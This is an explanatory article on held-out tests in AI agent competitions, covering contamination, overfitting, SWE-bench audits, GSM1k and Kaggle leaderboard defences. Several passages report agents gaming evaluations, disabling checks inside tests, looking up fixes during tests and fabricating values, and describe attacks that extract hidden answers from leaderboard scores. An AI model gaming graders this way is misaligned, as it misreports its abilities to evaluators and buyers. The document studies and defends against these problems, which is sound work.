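# Open Competitions for AI Agents with Held-Out Problems: Preventing Overfitting and Benchmark Gaming

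## What a held-out test is and how a score can mislead

In an open competition for AI agents, any team may submit its software, and an organiser runs every entry on the same problems and ranks the results. Many of these competitions use held-out problems, which the organiser keeps from the entrants and their systems until scoring. The practice comes from machine learning, where researchers have long trained a program on one part of their data and tested it on another. It has become harder to follow because the language models inside today's agents learn from a large share of the public internet, so their training data may include tests that have been published.

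### Agents, harnesses and test sets

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent uses such a model to take many actions in an environment, such as a website or a folder of code, to complete a task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an agent as a system that uses tools, makes one decision after another in a loop, and works out for itself how to reach a goal.

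*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of a login page that accepts an empty password. The agent receives the program's files and a description of the fault. It opens files, edits the code, runs the program, reads the error message and edits again, perhaps dozens of times. When it stops, the organiser runs tests, short programs that try to log in with an empty password and check that the page refuses. The repair counts if the tests pass and nothing that worked before has broken. The scoring program is called the grader. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such problems with a grader and a rule for adding up the results, so an agent that repairs 60 of 100 bugs scores 60%. A competition adds rules about who may enter, how often and by when, and usually a prize.

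The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and carries out the actions the model chooses. Anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and harness together, as Anthropic points out, and the harness can greatly affect the score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs tests of abstract reasoning, reports one model's results on unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The model's best score was 62.7% in a plain harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves.

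ARC Prize's testing policy sorts problems by who may see them. Anyone may study the public set. The semi-private set is unpublished, but ARC Prize sends its problems to outside companies' models during testing, because many of the strongest models run only on their owners' computers. Those companies must agree to retain no data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some problems may still leak over time. The private set goes only to a few trusted parties. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) gives stricter advice, based on experience at Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning contests. It recommends treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it "over the wire". Under that rule, a semi-private set counts as leaked after its first use.

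### Four ways a score can mislead

An agent might score 80% on a bug-repair benchmark and then repair a much smaller share of the bugs that a buyer gives it. Several things may have gone wrong, and we can tell them apart by asking who learned what and when.

| | Who learned | What they learned | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model | The problems, their answers or close copies | In training, before the test | The model trained on a web page that prints the corrected login code. |
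| Adaptive overfitting | The builders, or a program that tunes the agent for them | Which changes raise the score on this particular test set | Between entries, from the scores | A team enters 200 times and keeps every tweak that gains a point. |
| Selective reporting | The builders, but not their readers | Which version or run scored highest | After the runs, before publication | A company tests twenty versions and publishes the best one. |
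| Grader exploitation | The agent | How to satisfy the grader without doing the work | During the test | The agent deletes the check for empty passwords. |

Contamination is one form of leakage, which is any route by which information about the answers reaches an agent or its builders. It is often unintentional. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes: web crawls collect the benchmark's own files, blog posts and solution write-ups preserve the structure of the problems, and developers tune a model on question-and-answer sets that resemble the test. Some developers also include test problems on purpose. Paraphrased and translated problems also count as contamination, and a search for matching strings will miss them.

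One way to estimate the effect is to write a new test that closely resembles an old one and compare the scores. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites GSM1k, a set of new grade-school maths problems modelled on the public benchmark GSM8k. Accuracy was up to 13% lower on GSM1k for models in the Phi and Mistral families. The comparison depends on the two sets being equally difficult, though harder problems should lower the accuracy of every model, not just those in two families.

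Many agents can browse the web during a test, which gives them another way to find the answers. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found agents that looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. They call this "solution contamination", although it doesn't involve the model's training.

In adaptive overfitting the builders need never see a problem. Each score is a small hint about the test set, and a team that keeps whatever raises the score gradually fits its agent to the accidents of those particular problems. Statistics puts a ceiling on the damage. Suppose the *n* test problems are a random sample of the work in question, and the hints could have steered the builders to any of *M* different agents. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between test score and true success rate is, for all *M* agents at once, no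 more than

√( ln(2*M*/δ) / 2*n* ).

For a test of 300 problems and 95% confidence, this comes to about 8 percentage points for a single agent fixed in advance, and about 13 points if the hints could have led to any of a thousand agents. With 5,000 problems, the figures are about 2 and 3 points. They depend on *M* only through its logarithm, so even many hints do limited harm on a large test.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, start from this result and ask why reused tests have held up even better than the theory requires. They had Claude-based agents do machine-learning research on eight datasets, with only scores as feedback. They then condensed each agent's winning strategy into a message of at most 32 tokens (word fragments) and gave a new agent that message and the training data. The new agent largely matched the original result, and a message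 that short can carry little information about quirks of the test set. But when the researchers gave agents access to the scoring data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the result on that data was more than 10% better than on data the agents had never touched at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Because these agents could see the scoring data, this result is stronger evidence for keeping problems out of reach than for the danger of scores alone.

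Harnesses can overfit, just as models can. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites earlier studies in which automatically tuned harnesses memorised the practice tasks, and the gains shrank or vanished on new ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts tuning on the same problems that produce the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. As a rule of thumb, its guide suggests setting aside 20–30% of the problems and not using them until tuning is finished.

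Selective reporting can inflate a score even when the agent has learned nothing, because scores vary by chance and only the best may be published. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements in which single-run scores moved by several points through chance. An agent with an even chance of fixing each of 100 bugs will average 50 fixes per run, but the best of twenty runs will typically be near 59. Readers can allow for this only if they know about all twenty runs.

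Keeping problems secret doesn't stop agents from exploiting the grader, because an agent can cheat on a problem that nobody has seen before. In the logs of one bug-repair benchmark, Hamin and Edelman found agents that had disabled the checks inside the tests, and at least 0.2% of runs succeeded that way. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* points out that an agent can also fabricate a plausible value and get the same score as one that computed it.

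### How different the hidden problems should be

An organiser who hides the problems still has to decide how much they should differ from the ones entrants have practised on. For agents, this point goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). The paper notes that agent benchmarks typically have only a few hundred problems, and that a builder can program knowledge of those problems directly into the agent. In principle, a lookup table could score 100% on many of these benchmarks. The paper recommends that the more general an agent's purpose is, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set.

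In the bug-repair example, the least demanding test holds out new instances of a known task, meaning other bugs of the kind in the public set. Kapoor and colleagues further distinguish between bugs drawn from the same source as before and bugs that reflect a change in the world, such as a new version of the programming language. A harder test holds out whole tasks within a known field, where an agent that has practised repairing bugs must speed up a slow program or move it to a new database. An even harder test uses a new field, where the same agent must book travel or analyse laboratory data.

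Kapoor and colleagues' main case was WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The leading agent, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than double the best baseline from the benchmark's own makers. It used policies hand-written for the benchmark's specific tasks. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, it added "/user/" and the user's name to the web address, which would stop working if the site changed its address format. STeP's developersaimed to combine policies for tasks known in advance, so Kapoor and colleagues did not accuse them of anything. But the leaderboard would have badly misled someone choosing a web agent for other sites. Of the 17 agent benchmarks Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, only five had a held-out set at the right level, counting those whose makers had only announced one. Of the eight benchmarks meant to cover a whole field, one held out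 whole tasks.

Later work has mostly refined this scheme. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, separate four things that can be new to an agent: the user's instructions, the task, the environment and the domain. They complain that papers claim generality on incompatible scales, one because its agent moves objects around in various indoor rooms, another because its agent handles both travel and shopping sites. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) formally distinguishes unseen tasks in a familiar environment from environments that share nothing with the training set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires splitting the environments, not just the tasks. The work on self-evolving harnesses roughly follows this advice, using held-out tasks from the benchmarks it tunes on and five other benchmarks not used in the first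 stage of tuning.

Cruz and Aji would keep even the type of task secret. Entrants would know the input format and the time limits but not whether the task was extraction, reasoning or something else. Sculley and colleagues want every test problem to be sufficiently different from anything the system has encountered, but they leave open how to measure similarity and how much to allow.

### Why trust depends on unseen problems

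The argument from held-out tests to trust has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People use an agent's score to predict how well it will do new work.
2. Success on problems that the agent or its builders have already met mixes recall with ability.
3. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they cannot tell how much of a success is recall.
4. Therefore only problems that the agent and its builders could not have seen will separate the two.

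The claim about prediction has exceptions. Anthropic describes regression tests, which check that an agent still handles everything it used to handle, and familiar problems are the right ones for that purpose. But a buyer or a prize committee usually wants to know how an agent will do on new work. Sculley and colleagues illustrate how a score can mix recall with ability, using the example of a model that does well on a professional qualifying exam. Nobody can tell from the mark alone whether the model gained the expertise or had example papers in its training data.

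Publishing the training data would help less than one might expect. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that after rounds of crawling, cleaning and synthetic rewriting, it is hard to guarantee that the data contains no variant of a test question. Even the developers may not know whether it does.

The word "only" is the easiest part of the conclusion to dispute. Old tests can stay informative. Sculley and colleagues describe their surprise at research in which image-recognition models kept almost the same ranking on new pictures, after the field had reused one test set for years. This is good evidence that repeated scoring does less harm than people feared, but it offers little reassurance about contamination, because those models had not trained on the test pictures. Another objection is that auditors can look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour,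 as *Silicon Bureaucracy* proposes. An audit can show that two similar scores deserve different degrees of confidence, but it is much harder to use one to estimate what the model would have scored without the exposure. The GSM1k comparison comes closest to such an estimate, and it uses new problems. So the conclusion seems right about recall, but unseen problems are not enough on their own, because they do not prevent a grader from being fooled or many runs from going unpublished.

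The drawback is that readers cannot inspect the hidden problems either, so they have to trust the organiser that the answer key is right, that the problems are fair and that no entrant had an early look. ARC Prize acknowledges this in its policy, which it publishes for outsiders to audit and submits to a panel of academics for review. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a new programme in which the US standards agency acts as a neutral host and tests volunteered models on unreleased data. The dispute over who could see the problems in FrontierMath, a hidden mathematics benchmark, showed that an organiser's funding and ties matter more when nobody else can inspect the problems.

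Sculley and colleagues prefer a test that resists leakage to one that others can reproduce, and this is part of their case for calling competitions the "gold standard" of AI evaluation. Cruz and Aji think the secrecy can be temporary. In their design, the organiser releases the problems and the scoring code once the results are out, so that anyone can audit them, and has to find new problems for the next round.

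## SWE-bench Verified: a public coding test that entered training data

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of how well AI could repair software, and companies quoted its scores when they launched models. OpenAI, which had released the test, then stopped using it because models had trained on the answers and many of the problems were faulty.

### How the test works

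The problems come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Someone describes a bug or asks for a feature in a post called an issue, and a programmer later submits a code change, or patch, that resolves it. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, collected pairs of issues and patches from 12 open-source projects written in Python. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must write its own patch.

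The grader runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place. Tests in the second group already pass on the old code and must still pass after the agent's change. The agent sees none of these tests and gets credit only if they all pass. The original fix passes by construction, but any other solution has to satisfy tests that a programmer wrote with that fix in mind.

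Early on, some tests checked details missing from the issue, some issues were too vague to point to one solution, and some tests failed because of how the computer was set up. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, August 2024) presented these as a more reliable test.

### Why OpenAI retired it

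OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

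That percentage applies only to the problems o3 struggled with. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of all 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362.

In 49 of the 82, the tests accept only one way of writing the solution. One issue asked for a diagram tool to take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data to expect. The programmer who fixed it wrote a function named get_annotation, and the tests import it by that name, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. One came from a patch to the mathematics library SymPy that resolved three issues at once. The tests cover all three, but the agent reads about only one.

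The first evidence of contamination came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the website-building toolkit Django, require a new parameter named edit_only that the problem description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and correctly placed its introduction around Django 4.1.

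OpenAI then looked for the same thing across the whole test. For each problem, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests, along with 15 turns to try to draw details out of three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and in the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini produced the corrected rule for valid usernames when given only the ID of a Django problem.

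OpenAI published examples of memorised problems but no count for each model. Its post therefore shows contamination in models from three companies, but not how many points it added to their scores.

Faulty tests usually lower scores, while contamination usually raises them. A faulty test can reject a correct fix because the agent chose a different function name from the one the test expects. A model that remembers the original fix also knows the name, so it can pass tests that skill alone would not. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, lists a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, which means about 25 failures. Even if all 25 were among the 82 faulty problems, the model passed at least 57 of those. It may have guessed some of the names from the project's naming conventions, but recall very likely played a part.

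Tests can also be too lenient. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) used results from stricter tests for the top 30 agents and found that, for the median agent, 17.7% of the patches that had passed now failed. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so the test errors are far larger than the differences it appears to show. Fresh problems would remove the contamination but not these errors, which come from using a programmer's old tests for grading.

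### How to detect contamination

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so researchers look for signs in its output that it has seen the test problems. OpenAI gave a model a fragment of a problem and checked whether it could complete the rest. A correct completion is strong evidence of exposure if the missing text is too long or too arbitrary to guess. Reproducing a comment word for word is therefore better evidence than reproducing a two-line fix that most programmers would write the same way. Exposure doesn't prove that the score is inflated, because the model might have solved the problem anyway. A failed completion is only weak evidence that the model never saw the problem, since the developer may have trained it not to recite, or the tester may not have found the right prompt.

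A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random sequence that the makers of a benchmark put in its files so that AI developers can find those files and remove them from training data. A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on text containing it. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly by these markers and password-protecting published test sets. These measures would not have been enough for SWE-bench, because its answers were fixes already in the public code of Django, SymPy and the other projects, where nobody had marked them.

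A sharp fall in a model's accuracy on problems published after its training cutoff also suggests that it had seen the earlier ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, allows this comparison because it records when each problem appeared. The comparison is reliable only if newer problems are no harder than older ones. It also requires problems from before and after the cutoff, and SWE-bench Verified has none newer than today's models, which is one reason some contests collect fresh GitHub issues.

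Researchers can rarely search a model's training data, but when they can, they can compare its scores on problems that resemble the data with its scores on problems that don't. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the two groups on two older coding tests. Leaked answers may not explain the whole gap, because problems that resemble a lot of existing code may be common, easy ones.

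Researchers still need a closely matched new test, such as GSM1k, to measure how much contamination has raised a score, and such tests are expensive to make.

### GSM1k, a twin of a public maths test

Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, modelled GSM1k on GSM8k, which OpenAI had released in 2021. They describe the work in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). The models they compared are now old, but the method is still a good guide.

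Without using language models, human writers looked at three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that also took that many. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. This check and a general quality check cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. Because models do worse with large numbers, the team then removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

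The researchers checked the match in three ways:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one and paid them to spot the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- They gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The average was 4.07 on GSM8k and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new problems were perhaps slightly easier.
- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated GSM8k, and found little difference between the two sets.

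The last check matters most, because it shows what the gap looks like when contamination is impossible.

The largest drop from GSM8k to GSM1k was 8%, less than the 13% that Cruz and Aji quote for this comparison. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, regardless of size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did better on GSM1k. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard scored substantially lower on GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that their builders had been trying to raise their GSM8k scores.

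Chance alone could produce a gap of roughly three points between two sets of this size for a model that gets about 80% right. A small drop in one model therefore means little, and consistent drops across whole model families are more convincing. The researchers also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8k's test problems. Models more likely to generate it tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorised text seems to be only part of the explanation.

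Even the models with clear drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore lean towards thinking that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the answers.

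This helps to explain why contamination mattered so much on SWE-bench Verified, while the best models of 2024 showed almost no score inflation on GSM8k. A school maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a capable model gains little from remembering the answer. But when a SWE-bench Verified test requires a function name that the description leaves out, a model can't work out the name by reasoning. Contamination probably inflates scores most when the problems are flawed.

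### SWE-bench Pro and its hidden parts

When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it recommended Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 problems from 41 projects. These problems require much larger code changes. The projects' own fixes average 107 lines across four files, while 161 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified needed only one or two changed lines. To keep correct solutions from failing because they used a different function name, people added a list of requirements to each problem and stated any names that the tests expect.

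The problems are split into three sets, and anyone can download the 731 in the public set. Another 276 come from private code that Scale bought from startups, and Scale publishes only the scores on them. The remaining 858 resemble the public set but come from different open-source projects, and Scale holds them back to check for overfitting later. The startup code is semi-private in ARC Prize's sense, because outside companies' models receive it during testing, although Scale calls it private.

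For the public and held-out parts of SWE-bench Pro, Scale chose projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale expected this to discourage companies from training on the projects. The safeguard seems weak, since web crawlers can still collect the code. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro when it recommended the test, but it was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

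Models score lower on the startup code, but the size of the gap depends on the test conditions. In the original paper, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public problems and 9.1% on the startup ones. Those runs do not seem comparable. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* notes that some runs had a limit of 50 turns and others 250, and it lists public scores of both 23.1% and 41.8% for GPT-5. Four newer models used the same harness on both the public and startup problems. The table combines their public scores from Scale Labs with the startup scores that Morph copied from Scale's other leaderboard.

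| Model | Public problems | Startup code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

The margins of error are about 3 to 4 points on the public scores and about 6 on the others, so the drop for Claude Opus 4.6 could be chance, but the other three drops are too large for that. Contamination may explain some of the difference, but startup code may also be harder to work with. The 858 held-out problems would make a much better comparison, because Scale built them to match the public ones. However, Scale has said it will not publish those results on its public leaderboards, so outsiders cannot make that comparison.

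OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after five months, following a July 2026 audit of the public problems. The best score on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 problems as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers reviewed each flagged problem separately and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. As before, many tests required unstated details. Other tests let incomplete fixes pass, and some descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The true share of broken problems could be higher, since only the flagged ones were examined closely.

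Morph reports that an audit in May by another company, Datacurve, had already found that the graders accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' version history.

In September 2026, Scale released a revised public set of 642 problems that it had validated. Researchers have begun to use it. *ContextWeaver* (2026), for example, uses it in a study of agents' memory. The revised set has 89 fewer problems than the previous one, although OpenAI had counted at least 200 broken ones. Scale presumably repaired many of the rest or disagreed that they were broken.

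### Public errors and audit trails

Almost everything known about the faults in these tests comes from people who could read the problems. OpenAI did not build SWE-bench Pro but could audit the public part in detail. Outsiders have also found individual errors. Morph describes a report about a problem whose written requirements specify an empty value while its test requires "1", so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Another user found that slow tests could run past a 60-second limit and count as failures with no visible error.

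This is the best argument for keeping some tests public. Scale built the hidden parts of SWE-bench Pro in much the same way as the public part, so a similar share of those problems may be broken, and nobody outside the company can check. Faulty tests also make the drop in scores on startup code harder to interpret, because an agent that has never seen the code cannot pass them by remembering the fix. Even after a public test's scores stop being trustworthy, people can still use it to learn which kinds of problem go wrong. The research group Epoch AI, for example, labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still runs 484 of the 500 problems.

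Ganhotra proposes a rule for public and hidden tests alike: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also publish:

- how people reviewed the problems and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the organiser did to prevent and detect leakage
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner problems, if some are cleaner than others.

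The proposal responds to habits that Ganhotra documents. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a SWE-bench Pro score despite noting signs of memorisation beside it. In the same announcement, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test without disclosing what the test contained or how other companies' models scored. Even OpenAI's two audits fall short of the proposed rule, because the company published its totals but not its verdict on each problem, so anyone who wants to recalculate old scores without the broken problems has to repeat the audits.

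Most of this would be easy for an organiser to do, and very little of it requires revealing a hidden problem. The second score would have been especially useful for SWE-bench Verified, because it would have exposed any model that did much better on the suspect problems than on the clean ones. The weakness is that the organiser writes its own audit trail. OpenAI had three engineers check every problem in SWE-bench Verified before release and described the process openly, yet at least 82 faulty problems still got through. A record of careful review is useful, but it cannot replace having outsiders examine the problems.

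An organiser can let outsiders inspect some of the problems. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k secret at first but promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Pigott (2026) released 24 of the 100 new coding problems in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, with their graders and results, and held back the other 76. Working engineers wrote the requests for this test, so the graders do not depend on tests from an old patch. Before release, each grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change that did nothing. For nearly half of the problems, the grader also had to classify other sample patches correctly, including lazy ones and ones designed to fool it. Outsiders can check this on the 24 public problems, but what they learn about the other 76 depends on whether Pigott chose a representative sample.

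## Kaggle: thousands of entries scored on one hidden test set

Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, has hosted machine-learning contests since 2010. Entrants typically predict something, such as which medical images show disease or how many units of a product a shop will sell. Kaggle keeps the answers secret, but in a popular contest it may score tens of thousands of entries on the same hidden data. Its records are therefore some of the best evidence on how much adaptive overfitting happens in practice.

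### How Kaggle scores entries

In the traditional format, entrants download training data with the answers and test data without them, then upload predictions for every test item. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a chapter of a handbook for entrants, explains that Kaggle secretly splits the test items into two parts, usually at random but by date in forecasting contests. Scores on the first part determine the public leaderboard, which Kaggle updates throughout the contest. Scores on the second part determine the private leaderboard, which Kaggle publishes after the deadline and uses to award the prizes. Entrants don't get the answers to either part. One contest on photo quality used 3,600 items for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one.

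Each contest limits how many entries a team may submit per day, which slows down anyone mining the public scores for hints. Before the deadline, each team chooses its final entries, usually two, according to Packt. Without that rule, a team could submit hundreds of entries and be ranked on whichever one got the luckiest private score.

In newer "code competitions", entrants upload a program instead of predictions. They see only a few example items, and Kaggle substitutes the real test data when it runs the program. Sculley and colleagues describe isolated machines with no network access, so the test data can't get out and the program can't look up answers. The ARC Prize uses this format for agents. The format's main drawback is that each program must include its model, which excludes the many strong models that run only on their owners' computers.

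### How scores reveal the answers

Suppose the public leaderboard uses 1,000 yes/no items, and a team that knows nothing about the subject submits 400 sheets of random answers. The team can get a good public score in three steps:

1. It looks at the score of each sheet. A random sheet gets about 500 answers right, give or take 16.
2. It reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, so a sheet with 48% becomes one with 52%. The 400 sheets now average about 51.3%.
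3. For each item, it takes the majority answer across the 400 sheets.

On average, about 205 of the 400 sheets have the right answer to an item, and this number typically varies by about 10 from item to item. The right answer therefore leads by about half a standard deviation, and it wins the vote with probability

Φ(0.8 × √(400/1,000)) ≈ 0.69,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The team's public score is about 69%. Its true accuracy is still 50%, because the scores contained no information about any other items, and the private leaderboard would show this.

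Picking the best of the 400 random sheets would have given only about 55%. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, draw the same distinction between testing many models designed in advance and designing each one after seeing the earlier scores. For 400 sheets fixed in advance, *M* is 400, and the formula given earlier for *M* possible agents limits the gap between test score and true accuracy to about 7 points. The majority-vote sheet depends on 400 results, each above or below half, so *M* is 2⁴⁰⁰ and the limit rises to about 37 points.

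*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. With *k* entries and *n* items, the gain grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Kaggle rounds its scores to about five decimal places, but this does not stop the attack, which works even if each score is off by 1/√*n*, or about 3 percentage points in the example. A limit on entries is more useful because, at five a day, the 400 sheets would take 80 days to submit.

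Some contests leak their hidden answers faster because entrants submit probabilities and the scoring formula heavily penalises confident mistakes. An entrant can choose the probabilities so that each possible combination of answers to a small batch of items produces a different score. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) reports an attack on this kind of scoring that got a perfect score in the first stage of a cervical cancer screening contest and ranked fourth out of 848. The ranking was temporary because Kaggle intended that stage mainly to show entrants how they were doing.

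### The Ladder

The private leaderboard protects the prizes, but the public scores can still mislead entrants and spectators. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, keeps the public scores accurate by showing only clear improvements. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. The organiser chooses a minimum step, η.
2. When an entry arrives, the organiser computes its error rate on the public items.
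3. If this is lower than the displayed rate by more than η, the organiser displays the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, the organiser displays the old rate again.

With a step of one percentage point and a displayed error rate of 20%, an entry with 19.5% errors would still show 20%, while one with 18.2% would show 18%. Most of the 400 random sheets would therefore reveal almost nothing. Even with a tiny step, only six or seven of 400 random scores would set a new record.

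Blum and Hardt measure the leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed error rate and the true error rate of the best entry so far. With a suitable step, this is very likely to be no more than a constant times

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

The proof bounds how much an entrant can learn from the scores. All of it is contained in a list of which entries lowered the displayed error rate, and to what value. The rate can fall by η at most about 1/η times before it reaches zero, so the list takes only about (1/η) log(*k*/η) bits to write down. A shorter list allows fewer possible final entries, so the formula for *M* agents gives a chance error of roughly √(log(*kn*)/(η*n*)). The Ladder also hides improvements smaller than η, which adds an error of up to about η. A smaller η reduces this error but increases the chance error, and the two are about equal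 when η is (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

For 400 entries and 1,000 items, this expression is already 0.23 before multiplying by the constant, so it guarantees very little on a test of that size. But it grows slowly. With 40,000 entries it is still only 0.26, while √(*k*/*n*) becomes ten times larger. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than an error proportional to √(log(*k*)/*n*). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrows the gap between this limit and the earlier guarantee by adding randomness, which makes the error shrink as 1/*n*^0.4 instead of 1/*n*^(1/3).

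The right step is hard to choose before a contest begins, so Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder in which a new entry must beat the old best by one standard error of the difference between the two. They reran the photo-quality contest with it, using 1,785 entries from 200 teams. Two entries swapped places in the private leaderboard's top ten and three changed places in the public top ten, but none of these changes was statistically significant. This is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants. It is weaker evidence of how much good the Ladder would do, because the original contest had shown little overfitting.

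### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach. In their reusable holdout, the organiser tells entrants about the hidden data only when their results on the training data are misleading:

1. The organiser scores the entry on both the training data and the hidden data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as one point, the entrant sees only the training score.
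3. If they differ by more, the entrant sees the hidden score with some random noise added, and the organiser deducts one from a fixed budget of corrections.
4. When the budget runs out, the organiser stops answering.

The organiser also adds noise to the threshold so that no single hidden item has much effect on any reply. This prevents an entrant from gradually working out the answers to individual items. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data. The number of questions the organiser can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of the number of hidden items.

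Dwork and colleagues tested this on pure noise. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, and used half for training and half as the holdout. A simulated analyst chose 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both halves and combined them into a predictor. It scored over 63% on the holdout, though no predictor could have a true accuracy above 50%. With the reusable holdout, the analyst no longer overfitted. In a second test, where 20 of the attributes were slightly informative, the analyst still found a good predictor. These experiments show that the method can work in practice, but its formal guarantee doesn't cover them because they used less noise and a smaller margin than the proof requires.

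| | Ladder | Reusable holdout |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | The hidden items are a random sample, and each team has one account. | The hidden items are a random sample, and few entries do much better on the training data than on the hidden data. |
| **Cost to entrants** | They can't tell a small improvement from a step backwards. | They get noisy scores, and none at all once the budget runs out. |

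The assumption about accounts matters because, as *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows, the number of hidden items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. An organiser can avoid this problem, as Blum and Hardt suggest, by running a separate Ladder for each leaderboard rank instead of one for each team.

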